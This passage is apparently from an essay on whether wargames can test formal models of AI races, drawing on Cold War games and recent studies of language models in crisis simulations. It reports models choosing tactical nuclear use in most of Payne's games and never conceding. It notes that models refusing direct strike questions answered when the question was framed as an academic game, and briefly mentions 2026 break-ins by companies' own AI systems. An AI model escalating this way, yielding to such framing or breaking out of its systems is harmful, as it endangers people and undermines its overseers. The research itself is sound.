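The history only partly supports applying the Cold War lesson to AI races. The Cold War games were best at challenging doctrines, such as NATO's plan to end a war with a few nuclear shells, and at showing planners possibilities they had missed. Formal models changed mainly because theorists found logical faults in them or studied real crises. The record therefore gives more reason to expect that an AI game will reveal an overlooked move than that it will lead theorists to change a formal model.

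AI race models resemble the nuclear ones partly because formal models generally share the same simplifications. A model of a wage dispute, for example, also has one player per side and a short list of moves. A simplification is harmful only if adding back what it left out changes the model's result.

Even then, as with RAND's Red teams, it may be unclear which part of the model is wrong. The analogy is a reason to run an AI race game, but modellers can use the game to correct a model only if the organisers record what the players believed and why they made their choices.

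### Five shared assumptions

| Assumption | Cold War game that bears on it | AI game result that would count against a race model |
|---|---|---|
| Each side is one decision-maker | RAND's South Flank exercise, which split Blue into political and military sections | A company or government team makes choices that no single set of payoffs could explain |
| Players choose from a fixed list of moves | The Berlin games, in which Soviet teams sent East German troops | A team makes a plausible move outside the list, and adding it changes a rival's best reply |
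| Players know the payoffs | The SIGMA games, in which Hanoi's players valued the war more than American planners had assumed | Players' estimates differ enough to change which outcome is an equilibrium |
| Each side reads the other's moves correctly | RAND's European exercises and Proud Prophet | Rivals misread an offer to pause so often that it isn't worth making |
| A side can stop when it chooses | Proud Prophet | Teams decide to stop but can't, and the umpires did not cause this |

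The evidence on divided governments comes from games that RAND ran without computer players. *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1965) found that political and military agencies on the same side differed in how they saw a crisis and how they worked, so their actions did not always match their decisions. Political leaders were often slow to adapt their policies to what the command system could do.

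An AI company has similar divisions between executives, safety staff and investors. A divided board may still act like a single person with moderate views, so disagreement alone doesn't refute a model with one player per company. But some boards may not act like one person. Suppose three directors must choose between racing, pacing and pausing. Anna prefers them in that order. Ben prefers pacing, then pausing, then racing. Clara thinks half-measures are the worst choice, so she prefers pausing, then racing, then pacing. By majority vote, racing beats pacing, pacing beats pausing, and pausing beats racing. The company's decision therefore depends on which pair the directors vote on first, and no payoffs assigned to the company as a whole can reproduce that dependence. Wargame organisers could check for this effect by running the same scenario with one person in charge of each company and then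 with a board.

A model's fixed list of moves is easier to test. In most race models, a developer chooses only how fast or how carefully to work, but a wargame player might buy a rival or ask the government to take over the project. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found a list of answers too short when they asked eight language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, about nuclear policy. The arms control questions allowed only two answers, to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the language models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and each time proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

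A developer makes this kind of move when it offers to pause if its rival also pauses. Armstrong's 2013 race model cannot represent such an offer because each team chooses only once, but Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model can. If players in a game kept making conditional offers, that would therefore be evidence against Armstrong's model but not against Fudenberg and Koh's.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is more open to challenge on its assumptions about payoffs. In their example, firms race if the disaster rate is 0.3 and pace if it is 1.2, and both firms know the rate. If players with the same briefing wrote down estimates as far apart as these, the model would describe the situation wrongly, though it might still be right about how people act on their beliefs. A modeller could fix this by giving each firm its own estimate of the rate.

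Even models with private information usually assume that a firm knows its own payoffs, and this assumption is harder to fix. Nobody, including the eventual winner, knows what winning a race to AGI would be worth. A game can't supply the answer, because if the umpires announce on the last move that the winner's AI turned out to be safe, the players learn only what the umpires think.

Misread signals matter to a race model if they are common enough to change a decision. Suppose a company gains 5 if its rival joins a pause and loses 3 if the rival carries on. Pausing is worthwhile only if the rival has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of joining. Suppose also that the rival will join only if it reads the pause as an offer. Wargame organisers can then show the announcement to people playing the rival and ask what it means. If 5 out of 20 call it an offer, the exact 95 per cent interval runs from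 9 to 49 per cent, which includes the threshold, so it doesn't settle whether to pause. If 25 out of 100 do, the interval runs from 17 to 35 per cent, which is below the threshold, and the pause looks like a mistake.

The assumption that firms can stop if they decide to is easy to test badly. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that distrust each other race until disaster, so a game that ended that way would fit the model. A game would provide evidence against the assumption if two teams both decided to stop but couldn't, perhaps because their investors withdrew or their engineers left for a company that was still racing. People would have to play the investors and engineers, or the umpires would be deciding the result. The pauses of 2026 don't settle whether firms can stop, because stopping briefly to fix a security problem is easier than stopping when a rival seems about to win.

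### What is different about AI

Cold War games usually had two governments and an umpire who played everyone else. An AI race also has companies, which compete with each other and which their own governments can fund, sue or take over. Some organisers have begun to include companies. In 2025 the MIT Wargaming Lab ran a two-day game, Crisis 2030, in which 30 participants played the American, European and Russian governments and a private-sector team. This is a good way to study how companies and governments deal with each other in a crisis, but companies that share a team can't race each other, so an AI race game needs at least two company teams as well as the governments.

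Cold War games most often contradicted agreed alliance plans such as NATO's MC 14/3, and AI developers and governments have no such plan for a game to test. Mutual assured AI malfunction is only a published proposal. The closest equivalent is a company's written policy on when it would pause, and Anthropic changed its own in February 2026. Game organisers could put executives in the conditions such a policy describes and see whether they follow it. The result would be useful even if it had no bearing on any formal model.

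Some of the people who would make the real decisions in an AI race might agree to play in a wargame about one. This would answer much of Levine's complaint about "ersatz people", which applied to nearly every Cold War game. But an executive who expects rivals or regulators to learn what he did in the game may play more responsibly than he would act in a real race. Weinberger reportedly hid his part in Proud Prophet for fear that Moscow would hear of it, and such secrecy would be harder for an AI executive if his competitors were playing in the same room.

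The most helpful difference is that organisers can quickly check AI games against real events. Nobody could compare Proud Prophet with a nuclear war, and people could check SIGMA's forecast only because the United States later bombed North Vietnam. In 2026, AI companies responded within weeks to break-ins carried out by their own systems. An organiser could record what players did after a simulated break-in and compare it with what a company did after the next real one. If the players matched the companies in 15 of 20 decisions between two options, luck would be a poor explanation, since someone guessing at random would do at least that well only about one time in fifty.

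Such a record would also show how often games predict things that don't happen, which nobody knows for games like SIGMA. But it would cover only the small, frequent events, and players who correctly predict a two-week pause may still be wrong about the last month of a race to AGI.

### How games could mislead

The outcome of an AI race game may simply reflect its designer's opinions. The designer decides how close AGI is, how far behind China is, and whether the first to finish wins everything. If players race under those assumptions, this mostly shows that they understood the scenario they were given. Nuclear games had this problem too, but an officer could at least object that a Soviet division did not move as fast as the game assumed. Nobody has comparable experience of AGI, so players have little basis for telling the umpires they are wrong.

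Levine also worried that a game makes one course of events feel more likely than it is. Suppose an official knows of ten agreements between rivals, six of which held, and then plays a game in which an agreement to pause collapses. If she counts the game as one more case, her estimate that such an agreement will hold falls from 60 to 55 per cent. If the game is so vivid that she gives it the weight of ten cases, her estimate falls to 30 per cent. The drop to 30 per cent is enough to change the decision in the example of the company deciding whether to pause.

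In an AI race, the mistake could also be self-fulfilling. In the middle range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm does what it expects the others to do. Executives and officials who watch a simulated race that nobody can stop may come to expect a real one, and in that range the expectation is enough to start it. I think this is the strongest objection to AI race games, because it would apply even if the players behaved as real leaders would.

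Defenders of games can reply that formal models have the same faults. A modeller also builds in opinions about who wins and how much, and no player can object. A well-known payoff table in which everyone races can spread the expectation of a race as effectively as any game. A game can also include safeguards, such as a second control team, predictions written beforehand, and the kind of rerun Niblack and Kanter allowed for.

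This defence works well for games that include those safeguards, but poorly for a two-hour exercise that officials play once. A simple improvement would be to end each session by telling the players what other groups did with the same scenario, especially groups whose race ended differently.

### Whether the players have to be people

Researchers could run many more games if they didn't need human players. RAND's automated war game was an earlier attempt to replace them with programs. Levin and Builder explained in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (1982) that the reasons for the programmed players' decisions were meant to be explicit, so that analysts could argue about them.

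Language models have nearly the opposite strengths. They can propose moves that no programmer listed, but a researcher can't trace a move to a written rule. They will give reasons if asked, though those reasons may not have produced the choice.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made the first detailed comparison of language models with experts. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a two-move crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulated teams facing the same crisis. The researchers compared how often human and simulated teams chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

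The simulated discussions were much less like real ones. Players rarely disagreed and paid little attention to what others said, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did. These are serious defects if the simulation is meant to replace a crisis game, which is useful largely because people in it argue. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about nuclear decisions, because players had no nuclear option in either move.

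*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer language models with business students in four simulations, including one on Taiwan and one on the Arctic. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models predicted the students' choices hardly better than chance. But apparently only one group of students played each role, and a second group might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did.

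Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) did include nuclear weapons. In its 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

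Payne reports that language models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. None chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the scenario. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other language models and reached the tactical nuclear level in one of the six times it played a side. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and reached that level every time.

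Jensen and colleagues got results that look very different. They asked eight language models, also including GPT-5.2, about each of 76 crises several times. The language models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers, and either to threaten or to use them in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the language model.

Part of the gap comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. Payne's games lasted about sixteen turns on average. If a player threatens or uses nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of its choices, and each choice is independent, it will do so at least once in 74 to 98 per cent of sixteen-turn games. That is close to Payne's finding that each language model at least signalled with its nuclear forces in 93 to 100 per cent of its games. For actual use, at 2 per cent a turn, the same calculation gives 28 per cent, while the figure in Payne's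 study was between 64 and 86 per cent.

Payne's way of counting may explain some of the rest. He counted any action above a certain rung on the ladder as tactical nuclear use, but one of the rungs above it was a threat of strategic attack. Claude chose that threat at least once because it meant "staying below actual nuclear use". Some of the games in the 95 per cent may therefore have had no nuclear explosion.

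The instructions probably also led players to act out the designer's view. Payne told some players in the scenarios that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited this as a reason to press its advantage. The prompts described one leader as unpredictable, so Gemini was partly playing a role when it talked about using its reputation for unpredictability, though it did this far more often than the other two models.

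Other details of the setting can also change the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine language models on a game in which only one country has nuclear weapons and wins at once by launching them. Several of the models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the nine recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In Jensen's own study, a language model was asked each crisis question five times and gave the same answer every time to only 43 per cent of them.

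None of these studies compares language models with people in the same nuclear crisis. In Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's experiment with 115 human cabinets, only about 9 per cent used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, but each cabinet made that decision once, so the figure isn't comparable to a rate for games with many turns. A player with sixteen independent chances to use them, at 9 per cent each, would do so in 78 per cent of games, which is within the range Payne found. Real cabinets that refuse once would probably refuse again, so the figure for people should be lower, but nobody has measured it.

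One reason to expect people to be more cautious than language models is that the models learn from what people write, which can be bolder than what people do. Payne suggests that Cold War writing on tactical nuclear weapons may have made such weapons seem usable. Davison noticed at RAND that people who wrote boldly became cautious once they had to make decisions in a game, but a language model learns from their writing without having had that experience.

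For an AI race, the language models' failure to make concessions matters more than their nuclear strikes. If language models playing developers never give way when they are behind, even a thousand simulated races will contain no unilateral pauses, and a modeller may wrongly conclude that real companies would never pause first. Language models can still help find loopholes in the rules or moves the designer missed, because a person can judge whether a suggested move is plausible. They are also the right players for studying how they would behave as advisers to a government or company. To learn what executives and officials would do, researchers still need human players, or at least evidence that the language models choose as people do.

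Such evidence is scarce. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate people, 15 of which had checked only whether the behaviour looked plausible. Jensen and colleagues recommend giving experts the same scenarios as the language models. In an AI race game, organisers should give both the same decision about whether to pause. They should also recruit several groups of experts to see how much the groups differ, because language models can't be expected to agree with people more closely than people agree with each other.
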